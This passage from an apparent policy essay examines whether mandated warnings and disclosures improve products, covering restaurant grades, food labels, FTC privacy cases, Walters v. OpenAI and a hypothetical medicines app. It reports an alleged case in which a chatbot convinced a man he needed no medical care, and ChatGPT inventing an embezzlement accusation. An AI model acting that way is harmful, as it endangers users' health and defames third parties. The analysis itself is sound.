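Companies may also improve a product to avoid an embarrassing disclosure. Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which a company publishes facts about its product, customers change what they buy, and the company responds by improving. Some companies improve before customers react. Weil and colleagues cite research on American chemical firms that cut their toxic pollution after they had to disclose it, but before the public and press had responded. Such improvements are probably the most valuable of the indirect effects, because they protect everyone who uses the product.

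For years the leading evidence came from Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C since 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil found many of the eighteen disclosure policies they studied ineffective or counterproductive, but treated restaurant grades as a model of effective disclosure.

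Jin and Leslie had estimated the effect on illness roughly like this:

effect = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive illnesses)

The calculation assumes that, without the grades, food-borne illness would have followed a similar path in Los Angeles and elsewhere. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this assumption does not hold. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. The original method showed almost the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. Once they corrected the comparison, the effect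 in Los Angeles disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but conceded that the fall was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. The outbreak is a simpler explanation and fits the timing better, though theirs is possible because restaurant chains cross county lines. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Those findings are evidence that restaurants cared about their grades, but scores may have risen partly because inspectors became more lenient over time. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, mentions signs of this.

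Food labels provide better evidence that companies change their products. The United States required labels to state the amount of trans fat from January 2006, and manufacturers then removed or reduced it in many foods, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. As a result, even shoppers who never looked at a label ate less trans fat. Manufacturers were also under pressure from lawsuits, bad publicity and local bans. In 2015 the FDA decided that the main source of trans fat was no longer recognised as safe, which removed most of what remained.

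A label's design seems to affect whether companies respond. A review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, found two studies of labels that gave figures without interpreting them, and neither detected any change in recipes. Nearly all the studies of labels that interpreted the figures, such as with traffic-light colours, found some improvement. But when New York City made chain restaurants mark very salty dishes with a warning icon, the restaurants were offering as many such dishes about a year later as before, according to research cited in *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants*.

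California's Proposition 65 is closer to a pass-through duty, because it requires businesses to warn people about significant exposure to listed chemicals. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* repeats the state's examples of changes manufacturers made, including removing a cancer-causing solvent from correction fluid and reducing the lead in ceramic tableware. The state has an interest in publicising successes, however, and many businesses have instead posted a warning just in case. A sign costs less than a laboratory test or a lawsuit, and businesses are not embarrassed to post one when nearly every other business has one too.

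A warning gives companies a reason to improve a product only if improving it lets them drop the warning or show a better figure. A notice such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" gives them no such reason, because it stays compulsory however accurate the assistant becomes. A duty to warn whenever a model gets more than one dose in 1,000 wrong would give them a reason, since a developer or deployer could avoid the warning by fixing the errors. The duty would need a compulsory standard test, or some companies would avoid the warning by not measuring their errors.

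### Promises that companies break

The US Federal Trade Commission's privacy cases show that a document can help a regulator enforce the law even if hardly anyone reads it. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, and since its 1998 case against the web-hosting company GeoCities it has treated false statements about privacy as deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of breaking an earlier privacy settlement, and the agency did not have to find users who had read Facebook's privacy policy.

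Injured people can use public promises in lawsuits too. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT-4o could recognise people in serious medical crises and encourage them to get professional help. According to the complaint, the chatbot instead convinced a man named Scott that he didn't need medical care. No court has ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI's public claims about safeguards gave his lawyers an additional argument.

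This route works only if someone has made a promise to the public. Patients get much less help from a promise made to the developer in a contract they can't see. A firm can also protect itself by promising less, since a promise like "We may provide safety information" is almost impossible to break. A regulator usually acts after people have been harmed, so later users benefit most.

### Walters v. OpenAI

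People who think warnings mainly protect companies often cite *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had its press release and the legal complaint. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open documents on the internet, but after Riehl tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT had made up the accusation.

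OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists warnings that Riehl had received at sign-up or log-in, in the terms of use, and in a line below the text box about "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had also given him "flat-out fictional" answers before. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he knew within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

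Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. She gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

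| Ground | Why Walters lost | Part played by the disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| The output had no defamatory meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, and Riehl did not believe it | Important, together with Riehl's experience and ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date |
| OpenAI was not at fault | Walters did not show what a careful publisher would have done, or answer OpenAI's expert on its efforts to reduce errors | Supporting evidence that OpenAI had taken care |
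| Walters could recover no damages | He admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked for a correction | None |

The second ground was harder still for Walters because, as a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up, but the judge replied that this reasoning would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been.

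OpenAI would therefore have won this case without any disclaimers. Lawyers disagree about how much disclaimers would count in a closer case. The law firm Benesch reads the ruling broadly, to mean that explicit warnings stop a reasonable reader from taking a chatbot's statements as fact. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if disclaimers were enough on their own, there would be no point in bringing such cases. Quinn Emanuel (2026) describes the grounds as narrow. The narrow reading is more convincing, because the judge referred to a reader who knew what Riehl knew. OpenAI would find it much harder to defend a case in which a landlord rejected a prospective tenant because he believed a criminal record that the chatbot had invented. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that disclaimers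 may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

In this case, OpenAI's warnings to the user weakened the claim of someone else, Walters, who had no chance to read them or act on them. This is less unfair if the warnings stop the user from believing the false accusation, since an accusation that nobody believes does little damage. It would be unfair if courts assumed that every user had taken in a line of small print.

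AEI (2025), a think tank, defended the ruling, arguing that it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. The judge relied on evidence of OpenAI's work on accuracy, so a company that had only posted disclaimers might have lost on the question of fault. But Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the market leader, largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

The reasoning could even encourage developers to make deployers display warnings. Someone who reads an invented accusation in a product with no disclaimer has more reason to believe it, which would weaken the developer's defence. A warning is a weaker defence in a product-liability claim over a wrong dose, so a missing disclaimer matters less there.

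Companies accused of writing warnings for their own benefit can fairly reply that users need to know a product's limits. Riehl probably checked ChatGPT's claims partly because he knew that it invents things. Brenda Leong, a lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), thought that OpenAI's terms were meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to users, but also that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their doctor. Developers also say that they can't foresee every product or error. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* called it "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every way a model might go wrong, and said that OpenAI could not feasibly check the accuracy of every answer as ChatGPT wrote it.

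This defence is good for an error nobody could have expected, such as the accusation against Walters, but poor for one the developer's testers have already recorded. Software can't check every statement about every person, but it can compare a dose with an official list.

### Whether disclosure loosens restraint

A warning could also do harm if giving it made the company less careful. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore that reports experiments on conflicts of interest. One participant guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high.

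Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this arrangement, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

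Later experiments found that disclosing a conflict of interest can instead make advice less biased. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when people could penalise their advisers. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Sah later found that disclosure could make advice less biased where professional norms, such as a doctor's duty to put patients first, were strong.

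The owners of the medicines app are in a different position from a student advising on a jar of coins, so we can infer little about the owners from the size of these effects. But the conditions in which the effects occurred are relevant. A firm that can't be penalised and has no professional tradition may well treat "Check the label" as permission to stop trying to reduce its error rate. If the firm can remove the problem, and with it the need for a warning, the duty to warn may lead it to do so.

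### Protection that does not depend on the reader

Safety engineers try first to design a hazard out of a product, then to guard against it, and only then to warn people about it. A developer can apply this order to the medicines app in several ways, which place the burden on different people.

A developer can start by vetting deployers, so that only firms equipped to handle a hazardous capability get it. Anthropic already has programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences through which customers can apply for models with adjusted safeguards, while those who don't apply get the ordinary restrictions. Under a similar programme for medicines, the model could decline personal questions about doses unless the firm had shown how it would check the answers. The developer would pay for the staff, and honest small firms would face delays. Vetting can't stop an applicant from lying or from changing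 the product afterwards, and it doesn't cover models that anyone can download.

Limits built into a model or device protect people regardless of what the deployer says. The developer would pay to train a model to look up doses, while a model that refused to answer would leave patients with legitimate questions without help. The manufacturer of a drug-delivery device would pay to build in a maximum dose, but a maximum prevents only the worst errors. If the limit is 10 mg, the device can still give 9 mg to a patient who should have had 1 mg.

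Professional review can catch errors like that one, but it is expensive. If the app receives 10,000 dose questions a day and a pharmacist spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 333 hours a day, or roughly 42 pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. At $60 an hour, each answer costs $2, which the firm or its patients would have to pay. In some other areas, Anthropic waives review for decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. A similar exemption would not work for doses, because too little of a medicine can be as dangerous as too much. Pharmacists may also become less attentive, like the testers who approved an AI agent's dangerous commands.

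Warnings that the developer shows users directly come last in the engineers' order. They don't depend on the deployer's goodwill, but users still have to read them. If Google made deployers display a caution about accuracy, as it already makes them display its search suggestions, the burden on Google would be small, but deployers would lose some control over what their products show. A developer also can't warn about an error it hasn't recognised.
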